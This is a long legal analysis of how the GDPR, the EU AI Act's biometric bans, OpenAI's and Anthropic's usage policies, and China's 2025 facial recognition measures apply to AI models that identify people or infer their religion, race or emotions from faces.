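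The Court has not settled whether a guess about someone's religion based on their face reveals anything. The developer could argue that it doesn't, because faces are poor evidence of faith. A beard is much weaker evidence of a man's religion than a pharmacy order is of a customer's health. But the Court has already said that accuracy is irrelevant, and the developer would have to argue that its own product's answers are uninformative.

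The broad reading also causes trouble for harmless answers. If deduction is enough, a picture of a woman in a headscarf might be special-category data as soon as the user uploads it, and so might the sentence "she is wearing a headscarf", which a blind user may need. Under Recital 51, photographs should not "systematically" count as sensitive. The EDPB's video guidelines treat footage as sensitive when somebody processes it to deduce a sensitive trait. On that view, the description of the headscarf is ordinary data, while an answer about the woman's religion is special-category data. But the guidelines are older than the Court's statement that a company's aim does not matter, and the two are hard to reconcile completely.

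### Why the exceptions rarely fit a bystander

Article 9's ten exceptions do not include legitimate interest, the legal basis on which AI developers most often rely. Most of the exceptions are meant for employers, hospitals, charities, courts, researchers or public authorities. A company that runs a chatbot must rely mainly on explicit consent or the exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public".

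An account holder can give explicit consent for her own face but not for a man pictured on a tram, and he cannot consent himself because he does not know that the picture exists. The written release required in Illinois raises the same problem. The EDPB's video guidelines give the example of a hotel that wants its cameras to recognise VIP guests. The VIPs have all agreed, but the system has to scan every other guest to find them, so it is unlawful unless the others have agreed as well.

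The exception for public data does not cover every face online. It requires the person to have made the data public themselves, which rules out a picture posted by a friend or taken by a newspaper. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court looked for a deliberate choice, such as using a privacy setting to open a post to an unlimited number of people. The EDPB also says that someone who merely walks into a camera's view does not intend to publish sensitive information. A man who wears a prayer cap on a tram shows his religion to the other passengers, but this falls short of publishing it to the world.

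The exception applies to public figures who talk about themselves, but it is narrow even for them. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation in a public discussion. In 2024 the Court held that this did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation for advertising.

### The user's exemption

A complaint by the man on the tram against the user would probably fail. Article 2 exempts individuals engaged in "a purely personal or household activity", and a private question to a chatbot looks like one.

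The exemption ends when the activity reaches the public. In 2003 the Court of Justice ruled against Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish parish volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a home page, including that one had injured her foot. The Court held that the exemption did not apply because anyone on the internet could read the page, and that the mention of the injury was health data. In 2014 it held that a Czech homeowner's security camera fell outside the exemption because the camera also filmed the street. A user who posts the chatbot's guess with the man's picture would also lose the exemption.

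The household exemption does not cover the company. Under Recital 18, the GDPR applies to those who provide the means for household processing, as a chatbot company does. The company could claim to be merely a processor, the GDPR's term for a firm that handles data on someone else's instructions. That claim is plausible when a business customer has signed a contract saying so, but much less plausible for a consumer service, where the company decides how the model treats faces, how long to keep uploads and whether to train on them. When someone asks a private question, the user can therefore be exempt while the company is fully responsible, as can also happen under the AI Act.

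### What regulators have done

Clearview AI, the face search company, has been the main test of these rules. Several regulators have fined it for scraping photographs and turning them into searchable templates.

| Regulator | Announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
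| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

France added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with its order. Clearview has no office in the EU and has argued that European law does not apply to it. A British tribunal accepted this argument in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security bodies, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator on that point in October 2025.

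The regulators had an easy case on the substance. Clearview makes face templates to identify strangers. It had no consent, and someone who posts a holiday picture has not published a template of their face. The French regulator did not need to rely on Article 9, because it found that Clearview lacked even an ordinary legal basis under Article 6.

A developer that scrapes many of the same photographs as Clearview to teach a model what weddings and bicycles look like can say that its purpose is different. But its model may still learn to recognise some of the people in them, as the tests on CLIP showed. The Clearview decisions do not settle whether Article 9 applies to an ability the developer did not intend.

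In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, the EDPB considered whether AI models trained on personal data are anonymous. It said this depends on the model, although AI companies had suggested that a trained model contains only numbers and therefore no personal data. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A model that names a private person from a photograph would have trouble meeting this test. Refusing to name people would help only to the extent that the refusals withstood attempts to get round them.

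The opinion also accepts that legitimate interest can sometimes justify training, if the processing is necessary and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. It warns that unlawful training can affect whether later use of the model is lawful. However, it expressly excludes special-category data, so it does not explain how a developer could satisfy Article 9.

The board's guidelines on web scraping for AI training go a little further, confirming that a developer who scrapes special-category data needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9, according to Europrivacy, a data-protection certification scheme. They also suggest that a 2019 ruling about search engines may be relevant to data collected incidentally. The Court applied the ban on processing such data to Google only within its responsibilities and powers, which in practice meant when somebody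 asked it to remove a link. A similar rule for AI would let developers deal with sensitive data once they learned they had it, without having to prevent all such collection in advance.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would add two exceptions to Article 9. A leaked earlier draft would also have reversed the effect of C-184/20. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*, only data that directly reveal a sensitive trait would have counted as special-category data. The Commission dropped that change before publishing the proposal.

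One new exception covers developing and operating AI. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft by the body that represents national governments, would require a developer relying on the exception to take measures to avoid collecting special-category data and to remove any it found in its datasets or model. If removal took disproportionate effort, for instance because it meant re-engineering the model, the developer would instead have to protect the data from "being used to produce outputs" and from disclosure.

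Filters and trained refusals are obvious ways to protect the data. The exception would therefore make control over a model's answers a legal condition for keeping certain data in the model, which goes further than the present GDPR. The draft requires the protection to be effective, so refusals that users can easily get around might not be enough.

The exception would not help a face search engine, because the draft excludes cases in which the sensitive data are necessary for the purpose of the processing. A model used to answer a question about a stranger's religion would have the same problem. It is also unclear how the exception would apply to a bystander in an uploaded picture, because it mentions the "operation" of AI systems, but the duty to remove data concerns training, testing and validation datasets and the model itself.

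The other exception would cover verification when the biometric data, or the means needed for the check, are under the person's sole control, as when a template stays on her phone. A chatbot could let its owner log in by voice this way, but it could not compare two photographs of her neighbour under the exception, because the neighbour controls neither the data nor the means of checking it. The Council's draft adds that EU or national law must authorise the verification.

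The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* welcomes the verification exception and supports the aim of the AI exception, but asks for a clearer scope and for safeguards throughout a system's life. The board and the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions objected much more strongly to a proposed change in the definition of personal data. Information would no longer be personal data for a company that could not reasonably identify the person it concerned. A developer could then have argued that it could not identify the man on the tram, and that the GDPR therefore did not apply to his picture.

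EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the existing definition of personal data and would allow sensitive data in biometric verification and AI training, with safeguards. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Daten-Omnibus* that the AI exception covers only incidental remnants of sensitive data in training data, and that the company must delete these or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs.

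A separate new article would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for AI. *AI* (2026), a statement by noyb, the campaign group Schrems founded, calls this a "digital expropriation" because the article would assume that the companies' interests prevail. Cornelißen, by contrast, expects that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. Either way, a company that processed faces to identify people would still need an exception under Article 9.

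None of this is law yet, so developers still have to comply with Article 9 as it stands. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the European Parliament expects to agree on its own in February 2027. Two weeks before the Council's vote, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament still disagreed widely.

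### What a model can tell from a request

Four people might each upload a portrait to a model and ask who the woman in it is. The first is labelling a photograph of his late grandmother, and the GDPR does not protect the dead. The second works for a picture agency that has the sitter's explicit consent. The third is a detective, whose work falls under a separate EU law on policing. The fourth wants the surname of a woman who has blocked him online. The legal position differs in each case, but the model receives only a portrait and the same question. If the users explained their circumstances, the model could not check what they said.

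Under the GDPR, a company should settle such matters beforehand. It has to define its purposes, choose a legal basis, keep evidence of consent and assess the risks of processing likely to be dangerous. A company can therefore decide that its product will not identify people, and train the model accordingly. This is a sensible way to avoid falling under Article 9, but the article does not require the model to refuse in all four cases. It also does not prevent a model from reading a name in a caption, which involves no biometric processing.

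Rules about sensitive traits are easier to write for the model. The Court has said that the company's aim does not matter for these traits, and the model can detect that it is about to state a stranger's religion, whatever the user's reason for asking. An instruction not to guess such traits from photographs follows the GDPR quite closely. It needs an exception for people who have made the trait public themselves, because refusing to state a well-known religious leader's faith, for example, protects nobody's privacy.

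## The EU ban on biometric categorisation and its copies in usage policies

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans the use of AI systems that sort individual people by their biometric data to deduce or infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life, even with their consent. Under the GDPR, explicit consent can make it lawful for a company to work out someone's religion from their face. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the AI Act is supposed to leave the GDPR unaffected, and asks for guidance on cases that one law allows and the other forbids.

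The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published the main guide to the ban's meaning, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission recommends reading the bans narrowly, partly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

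### The five conditions

The European Commission divides point (g) into five conditions, and the ban applies only to systems that meet all five. Suppose again that a user photographs a man on a tram and asks a chatbot what the man's religion is.

The first condition is that somebody places the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. The chatbot's developer has done this, and the Commission stresses that a user's private purpose does not relieve the provider of its duties. Releasing the model free under an open-source licence would not exempt the developer either, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover Article 5.

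The second condition is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model. The system must be a "biometric categorisation system", which the Act defines as one whose purpose is to assign people to categories based on their biometric data. The chatbot was not built for that purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes from the Commission's examples that a system's objective and design are central to whether the ban applies, and that biometric analysis alone does not trigger it. On that reading, a single answer about the man on the tram would not make the chatbot a banned system, but a transport company would be running a banned system if it used the same model to record every passenger's religion.

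Third, the system must categorise people individually. Describing a group without analysing any individual does not count. But the European Commission considers software to be categorising people individually if it estimates each passer-by's age, gender or ethnicity from bodily features, even when the operator only wants to count passers-by.

Fourth, the system must rely on biometric data. The AI Act's definition leaves out the GDPR's requirement that the data allow or confirm unique identification, so a measurement of a face, voice or typing pattern can qualify even if it is too imprecise to identify anyone. The vectors a chatbot computes from a photograph could therefore be biometric data under the Act even without the evidence of identifiability that an Illinois plaintiff needs.

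The Commission does not count categorisation by clothes or accessories, such as scarves and crosses, as biometric. If the chatbot answers "probably Muslim" because the man is wearing a prayer cap, the answer falls outside point (g). If it gives the same answer because of his face, this condition is met. The distinction makes sense for a purpose-built system, whose designers know what it measures, but it is very hard to apply to a multimodal model, which processes the cap and the face together. The developer would struggle to show which of them produced the answer. The model's own explanation would not settle the matter, because it might mention the cap even if the answer was based on the face.

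The Commission's examples of banned systems include one that claims to deduce people's religious orientation from their tattoos or faces. A tattoo of a cross therefore counts as biometric evidence of a person's religion, unlike a cross worn on a chain.

The last condition is that the system must deduce or infer a trait on the closed list. The Commission's other examples include a system that "claims" to tell a person's race from their voice, which suggests that a vendor cannot escape the ban by proving that its product does not work. Sorting people by skin or eye colour is not banned. A model that describes a woman as dark-skinned is reporting a colour, while one that calls her Black is probably naming a race, although many people would use the two descriptions interchangeably. It is also unclear how far the list covers ethnicity, since the Act mentions only race while the GDPR mentions racial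 and ethnic origin.

The Future of Privacy Forum raises the problem of systems that avoid an explicit inference but allow much the same outcome. Software might, for example, sort faces into numbered clusters without naming any group, even though nearly everyone in a given cluster belongs to the same group. The output labels alone would not reveal this to a regulator, but the way customers use the clusters might.

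### What the ban leaves out

The Act's definition of biometric categorisation excludes a feature that is purely ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. The European Commission gives the example of an online marketplace filter that analyses a shopper's face or body so that she can preview a product on herself. The filter has no use apart from the marketplace. The Commission contrasts this with a system that guesses social media users' politics from their photographs to send them targeted messages. That system might be ancillary to the advertising, but it is not technically necessary. A chatbot developer who invoked the exclusion would have the same problem, because a chatbot can work without guessing anyone's religion.

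Point (g) also does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. This exclusion exists largely because developers cannot tell whether a dataset under-represents a group unless they know which people in it belong to that group. The Commission's example is a recruitment algorithm that gives members of an ethnic group a lower chance of an interview because its training data are skewed. Labelling the data can reveal and correct the problem, and the Act may require it for some high-risk systems. The exclusion also covers police who filter suspected child abuse images by age, hair colour or scars to identify the victims. Because the dataset must be lawfully acquired, a developer who scraped portraits in breach of the GDPR cannot rely on the exclusion.

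Age, sex, height and hair colour are not on the closed list, so the ban does not cover a checkout camera that estimates whether a customer is over 18. Health and disability are missing too, although the GDPR gives health data special protection. Unless the Act bans it, a system that categorises people by a trait the GDPR protects is classed as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Legislators have postponed these duties for stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. Until then, a company selling software that guesses illnesses from faces has to comply with the GDPR but not with the AI Act's high-risk rules.

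### The other biometric bans and the fines

Point (e) of Article 5 bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or security-camera footage, which is how Clearview built its product. The European Commission says the ban does not cover voice samples, or collections of faces that a developer uses to train a model without identifying the people in them. Point (e) therefore does not normally cover a general-purpose model's training set, even if the model can later identify some of those people.

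Point (f) bans AI systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data. A system may detect that an employee is smiling but may not infer that she is happy. A call centre may use voice analysis to track anger in its callers but not in its staff.

Point (h) concerns live remote identification, such as cameras that match the faces in a crowd against a watchlist. It bans only the use of such systems by or for law enforcement in publicly accessible places, not their sale. National law may still allow this use to look for missing people and certain victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find people suspected of serious crimes.

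A company that breaches any of these bans can be fined up to €35 million, or up to 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. Authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025, although the Future of Privacy Forum describes the supervision system as highly fragmented.

### What a general-purpose provider has to do

The bans apply to both general-purpose and single-purpose systems. The European Commission says providers must not market a system that is "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. It expects them to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to exclude prohibited uses in their contracts. Customers should not bypass the safeguards.

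The Commission expects less of providers when a ban depends on a very specific purpose, as all the biometric bans do. In these cases a provider may have few ways to prevent misuse and will have to rely mainly on instructions to customers and restrictions in its terms. Monitoring may be appropriate in some cases, but it should not become general surveillance of customers. The guidelines give the example of a general-purpose system that can recognise emotions. Its provider may not know whether a customer is using it in an office or whether a medical exception applies. The provider can still forbid the prohibited use in its terms, and it should act if it learns that a customer is breaking them.

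For point (g), the guidelines call for something very like a usage policy, and they do not state that a model must refuse to guess a stranger's religion. A regulator could still argue that more is feasible here than with emotions. Whether an emotion inference is lawful depends on where it happens, which the model cannot determine. But when a user uploads a photograph of one man and asks about his religion, the request contains most of the relevant facts. The model cannot determine whether the user is labelling a lawful dataset, but presumably few people who ask about a single photograph are doing so.

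A more recent amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deals with the same problem in the law itself. It is part of the Digital Omnibus package but separate from the proposed GDPR changes, which are still under negotiation. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The February 2025 guidelines do not cover them, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

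The new bans can apply to a provider that never intended its system to make such images, if the images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's recitals list measures a provider could take, including "refusal training". The European Parliament and Council made no similar addition to point (g).

A developer could argue from this that the legislators knew how to impose a duty to prevent foreseeable misuse and chose not to for biometric categorisation. A regulator could reply that the Commission had already read such a duty into all of Article 5, and that the amendment only spelled it out for two especially harmful uses. The developer seems to have the better argument, since the Commission wants the bans read narrowly. Training a model not to infer sensitive traits from faces is a sensible precaution under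 point (g), but not clearly a legal requirement.

### From Article 5 to OpenAI's terms

On 29 January 2025, OpenAI updated its usage policies to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws", according to its changelog. The entry does not name the AI Act, but a connection is likely because Article 5 began to apply four days later. The Commission published its guidelines six days after the update, so OpenAI could not have used their narrower readings.

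OpenAI's help page on prohibited practices paraphrases Article 5 item by item for customers located or established in the EU. Its usage policy also contains the bans but applies to customers everywhere, so a firm in Texas has to follow rules modelled on a European statute that may not apply to it. The October 2025 policy included the clauses on face databases and live identification. The version effective from 20 November 2026 still contains the biometric clauses, and its changelog entry lists no change to them.

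| Subject | AI Act, Article 5 | OpenAI's help page | OpenAI's usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive traits | Inferring a closed list of traits from biometric data | Same list, with the exceptions merged into one | Evaluating or classifying people by social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data |
| Face databases | Untargeted scraping from the internet or security cameras | Same | Any face recognition database without the consent of the people in it |
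| Emotions | Inferring them at work or in education, with medical and safety exceptions | Same | Nearly the same |
| Live identification | Law enforcement use in public places, with three exceptions | Same | Use by anyone in public places |

The help page follows the Act closely but misstates point (g). The Act has one exclusion for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets, which anyone can use, and another for categorising biometric data in law enforcement. OpenAI combines them into a single exception for inferences from lawfully acquired datasets "in a context such as authorized law enforcement". A company that wanted to label its training portraits by ethnicity to check for bias might wrongly conclude that the exception was meant for the police, while a less scrupulous one might conclude that it could infer anything it liked from lawfully obtained pictures.

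The usage policy departs much further from the Act. Its clause on classifying people appears to merge point (g) with Article 5's separate ban on social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personality. The Act bans such scores only if they lead to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. OpenAI's clause has no such condition and forbids the "evaluation or classification of individuals" by their personal traits in general. Read literally, it would bar a football coach from asking ChatGPT which player has the right temperament to be captain. OpenAI presumably does not want to ban that, so the clause depends on the company's staff to decide which breaches matter.

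The clause gives "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example of what it forbids, but does not specify which attributes are sensitive. Health and disability would surely qualify, although point (g) omits them. The clause also does not require the inference to come from someone's body. Using a model to guess people's religion from their headscarves or surnames would fall outside point (g), but a customer who did so would have difficulty arguing that OpenAI's terms allowed it. The policy does not define biometric data either, so a casting agency that sorted actors' portraits by hair colour, with their permission, would comply with point (g) but might still breach its contract with OpenAI.

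For face databases, point (e) depends on how the faces were collected, while OpenAI's clause depends on whether the people agreed. Suppose an employer builds a face recognition database from staff badge photographs without asking anyone. Point (e) does not apply because the employer has not scraped anything, but the employer has broken OpenAI's rule. The European Commission gives the example of investigators using a crawler to collect pictures of trafficking victims whom their traffickers have advertised on social media. The ban does not cover this because the scraping is targeted. OpenAI's clause would require consent from the victims, whom the investigators are still trying to find.

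A consent test could in theory be more permissive than the Act, but untargeted scraping collects pictures of people without asking them, and the Commission says that posting a picture of oneself is not consent to appear in a face recognition database. Consent is also central to the Illinois Act and an exception under the GDPR, so OpenAI may have chosen a condition that makes sense under several laws. However, the clause does not include the written notice and release that Illinois requires.

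OpenAI's clause on live identification omits the Act's reference to law enforcement. A supermarket that used cameras to spot banned shoplifters at the door would therefore breach OpenAI's policy but not point (h), though it might well breach the GDPR. A police force looking for an abducted child would also breach the policy, even in a country whose law allowed the search, because the clause contains none of the Act's exceptions.

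OpenAI's clause on emotions is the closest to the Act, but the two can still differ. Neither the clause nor point (f) mentions biometric data. The Commission's guidelines limit point (f) to emotions inferred from biometric data, and conclude that inferring them from written text is not covered. A manager who asks ChatGPT whether an employee's email sounds angry therefore does not breach point (f), but the request still fits the wording of OpenAI's clause because it infers an individual's emotions in the workplace.

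OpenAI introduces its biometric clauses with the words "you may never use our services for", but its policy later allows exceptions. The company may grant them to specific partners, case by case, after considering the partner and its commitments, the proposed use and the safeguards. It gives national security, intelligence and law enforcement work as an example, so a police force looking for the abducted child could ask for an exception. If OpenAI refused, the force could not point to a rule that entitles it to one. The Act, by contrast, sets public conditions for its exceptions and generally requires police to get prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority for live identification.

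### Anthropic's wording

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, copied more of the Act's language. Its *Usage Policy* forbids customers from using its models as part of "any biometric categorization system" that infers people's race, political opinions or the other traits in point (g), which it lists in the same order as the Act. Trade union membership is the strongest sign of copying, because few people would worry about software that recognised trade unionists by their faces, and an American company would be unlikely to include it without working from the European text.

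The clause already appears in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June 2024, a week before the date of the Act and almost eight months before the ban applied. The final wording was public by then, because the European Parliament had approved it that March.

Anthropic's clause is much narrower than OpenAI's because it keeps the closed list. It does not stop the casting agency from sorting portraits by hair colour, or the coach from choosing a captain. But Anthropic did not copy the Act's exclusion for labelling datasets. Its broader proviso permits analysis that the individuals have agreed to, as well as aggregated or anonymised analysis, as long as nobody uses it for a purpose the section prohibits. This condition makes the proviso partly circular, because if inferring race from faces is itself a prohibited purpose, consent might not make it permissible.

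Anthropic's rule on inferring emotions has moved closer to the Act's but is still broader. The 2024 policy banned building or supporting systems that infer people's emotions, without exceptions. The current policy adds the Act's exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but it applies everywhere, while the Act's ban covers only work and education. A call centre that analysed callers' voices for anger would not breach point (f), but it would breach Anthropic's terms unless the callers had agreed or the company had a medical or safety reason.

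Anthropic's policy forbids collecting biometric data without permission and tracking people without their consent, including by facial recognition. It has no separate clauses on scraped face databases or live identification. The tracking rule covers recordings as well as live images, so it would stop a customer from searching last month's security footage for someone, which OpenAI's clause on live identification would not. Anthropic's 2024 policy expressly let police analyse data to find missing persons. The current policy does not mention this, although the company says it may adapt its restrictions in contracts with some government customers.

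### The case for and against wide wording

A company lawyer could give good reasons for preferring OpenAI's approach. The exclusions in point (g) depend on facts the company cannot see, such as whether a customer acquired its dataset lawfully. Several distinctions that narrow the ban, including the one between a face and a scarf, come from guidelines that a court could reject. If a policy repeated every exclusion, customers could argue that they qualified for one, and the company would have to investigate. Under a wide clause, the company can close a suspicious account without proving a breach of the AI Act, and can choose not to act against the football coach.

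The main objection is that honest customers read and obey the terms. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a bank's selfie check rejects customers from some ethnic groups more often than others. She has 10,000 portraits of consenting volunteers and wants a model to label each one by apparent ethnicity so that she can compare error rates. The Act's exclusion for labelling datasets appears to cover this work. OpenAI's policy appears to forbid it, because she would be classifying individuals by their biometric data and the clause has no exception for consent. Anthropic's proviso probably allows it, although she might want to ask Anthropic first.

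EU law has recently become more favourable to such audits. Before 2026, the Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a special legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council extended it to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, calling this work a substantial public interest. OpenAI's clause can therefore prevent a customer from carrying out an audit that the legislators deliberately permitted.

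The practical loss is probably smaller than this suggests. The new legal basis applies only if the auditor cannot do the work with other data, such as synthetic faces, and she must delete the sensitive data once she has corrected the bias or no longer has grounds to keep them. No other party may receive or access the data, which could rule out sending the portraits to OpenAI's servers even if OpenAI's policy allowed it. She could run an open-weight model on her own computers instead. OpenAI's wording mainly affects auditors whose volunteers have given explicit consent, because those auditors do not need the special legal basis and could lawfully use an outside service.

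The broader wording may also give OpenAI little extra legal protection. The Commission expects a provider's terms to exclude prohibited practices, and a clause that copied the Act's closed list would do that. Forbidding customers to evaluate anyone's "personal traits" adds no protection under point (g). It might weaken the company's position, because a regulator could ask how OpenAI enforces a rule that many ordinary conversations break.

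The wider wording is easier to defend where it forbids inferences about sensitive traits whatever the evidence. Nobody can reliably tell whether a model guessed a man's religion from his face or from his prayer cap, so a rule confined to biometric data would be very hard to enforce. But forbidding these inferences does not require a ban on evaluating personal traits in general, and it is compatible with an exception for labelling datasets with the consent of the people in them. Without that exception, the auditor would have to apply for case-by-case approval, which OpenAI says it grants to "specific partners". A police force or a large company might get approval fairly easily, but a small research group probably has less chance.

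## China: the 2025 measures on facial recognition

China's facial recognition rules mostly concern how companies collect and store face data and what they must offer people who refuse a scan. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and the Ministry of Public Security issued the rules, usually called the Measures, in March 2025 as Order No. 19. A 2023 draft also restricted inferences about ethnicity, religion and health, much as the EU later did, but the final text contains no such rule.

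### Faces under the Personal Information Protection Law

The Measures build on the Personal Information Protection Law, which has applied since 1 November 2021. Article 28 lists biometrics as sensitive personal information, along with religious belief, health, financial accounts and a person's whereabouts (China Justice Observer's translation, *Personal Information Protection Law of China*, 2021). A company may process such information only for a specific purpose, when necessary, and under strict protection. Article 29 also requires separate consent, which a company cannot bundle into its general terms. Unlike the GDPR, the law treats biometrics as sensitive whatever the purpose of the processing.

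Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025) describes a recommended national standard under which people give separate consent by actively cooperating, for example by looking straight at a scanner. Just walking into an area with cameras may not count as consent. Chinese courts have also been strict about reusing pictures taken for another purpose. *What You Need to Know When Using Facial Recognition Technology in China?* (Gong and Luo, 2025) describes a case against a zoo that had photographed a visitor for his annual card and then used the picture for facial recognition. The court held that he had not validly consented because the zoo had not told him about the second use.

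The law also allows some processing without consent, though it has no general equivalent of the GDPR's legitimate interest basis. Article 13 lets companies reasonably process information that people have disclosed themselves or that someone else has lawfully disclosed. This is wider than the GDPR's exception for public data. Under Article 27, the person can refuse, and the company needs consent if the processing may significantly affect that person.

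It is unclear how the consent rules apply to a portrait on a public website. Article 13 waives consent when another legal basis applies, while Article 29 requires separate consent for sensitive information and lists no exceptions. A developer that trains on public portraits would rely on Article 13, and someone who objected would rely on Article 29.

Article 26 allows operators to install cameras and identification equipment in public places only when necessary for public security, and requires them to put up prominent signs. They need separate consent to use the images for anything else.

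### What Order No. 19 requires

The Measures took effect on 1 June 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a full English translation, *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025). Most of the 20 articles concern organisations that scan faces to check or discover who people are.

Suppose a gym in Shanghai wants its members to enter by scanning their faces. Article 4 requires a specific purpose and "sufficient necessity". Baker McKenzie thinks a practical benefit such as convenience can be enough. Conventus Law had read similar wording in the draft to mean that face recognition must be the only way to achieve the purpose. The gym would struggle to meet that standard because members could use a plastic card instead.

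Before scanning anyone's face, a gym must assess the risks, including leaks and illegal sale of the data, and keep the assessment for at least three years. It must tell members why it needs their face data, how long it will keep the data and how they can exercise their rights. If the gym relies on consent, it must get that consent separately and make it easy to withdraw, although withdrawal does not make earlier scans unlawful. For children under 14, a parent or guardian must consent.

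Article 10 requires a gym to offer members who refuse a face scan another reasonable and convenient way to enter. *New Rules on Facial Recognition Released* (Wang, 2025) links this rule to public concern about compulsory scans at hotels and housing estates. The measures also prohibit the gym from installing facial recognition devices in its changing rooms.

A gym must store facial information inside the recognition device and may not send it over the internet, unless a law allows this or the member separately consents. A cloud-based entry system therefore needs more permission than a self-contained scanner. Once an organisation has stored the faces of 100,000 people, it has 30 working days to file details of its system and its risk assessment with the provincial internet regulator.

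Article 11 encourages organisations to check identities through the national population database and the state's online identity service. This could reduce the number of private face databases, but it would also give the state a larger role in everyday identity checks.

The Measures set no fines of their own and refer to other laws. According to Conventus Law, fines under the Personal Information Protection Law can reach CNY 50 million (about $7 million) or 5 per cent of the previous year's revenue.

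### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Organisations that already held facial data on 100,000 people when the Measures took effect had until 14 July 2025 to file, according to Bird & Bird's *China Data Protection and Cybersecurity*. Beijing also ran a campaign against compulsory face scans in public venues, including hotels, transport and shops.

Penalties have sometimes been small. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the regulator in a district of Chongqing fined a company CNY 10,000, about $1,400. The company had secretly installed cameras in a sales office and stored more than 5,000 facial records for marketing without telling customers or getting their separate consent.

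The CAC publicised a very similar case on 15 September 2026, which may be the same one. 新华网's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), a notice on the website of the state news agency, describes a Chongqing property company that identified customers by their faces and matched them with sales intermediaries. The notice cites the privacy law and the data-security regulations but not Order No. 19. If the cases are the same, it probably omits the Order because the company had collected most of the faces before the Measures applied. HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases*, calls the Chongqing case the first published case it has seen that directly involves Article 26 of the privacy law.

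In April 2026 the CAC and two ministries announced a new series of enforcement actions. China Briefing's *China 2026 Personal Information Protection Enforcement* (2026) describes them as a shift from writing rules to testing whether companies follow them. One target is unnecessary reliance on facial recognition, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens privacy protection as infringement cases revealed* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *短信被利用、人脸信息乱采……公安部公布网络安全行政执法10起典型案例* (2026), police in Gansu province found an amusement park in July whose lockers and entrance gates worked only by face scan. Article 10 of the Measures was written to stop this practice.

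Two of the ten cases in the CAC's September notice involved generative AI, but neither concerned what a model may say about a face. One company had not labelled AI-generated content, and the regulator took its app offline. The other had passed users' questions to several large models without a required security assessment.

Industry commitments have also focused on scanning. In June 2025 the Cyber Security Association of China and about 40 companies published a compliance initiative on facial recognition. Bird & Bird's summary of it lists consent, encryption and alternatives to face scans, but no rules for a chatbot's answers.

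Order No. 19 does not cover voices, but the privacy law does when they are biometric information, and China's civil law also protects them. A Supreme People's Court model case from June 2025 shows that commercial use of an AI-generated copy of someone's voice can infringe that person's rights if listeners can still recognise the voice.

### What the regulators dropped from the draft

The draft that the CAC published for comment in August 2023 was stricter than the 2025 measures on several points, as the summaries by Conventus Law and Akin's *Cyberspace Administration Publishes Draft Policy on Facial Recognition* (2023) show.

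| Subject | 2023 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Using face recognition, and supplying face recognition products or services | Using face recognition, except for research and training |
| Sensitive traits | Limits on analysing race, ethnicity, religion, health and social class | No specific rule |
| Other ways to check identity | Preferred if they work equally well | Required as an option if they work equally well |
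| Filing | Any use in public areas, or more than 10,000 people's faces stored | 100,000 people's faces stored |
| Original face images | No retention unless anonymised | No specific ban, but facial information kept only as long as necessary |

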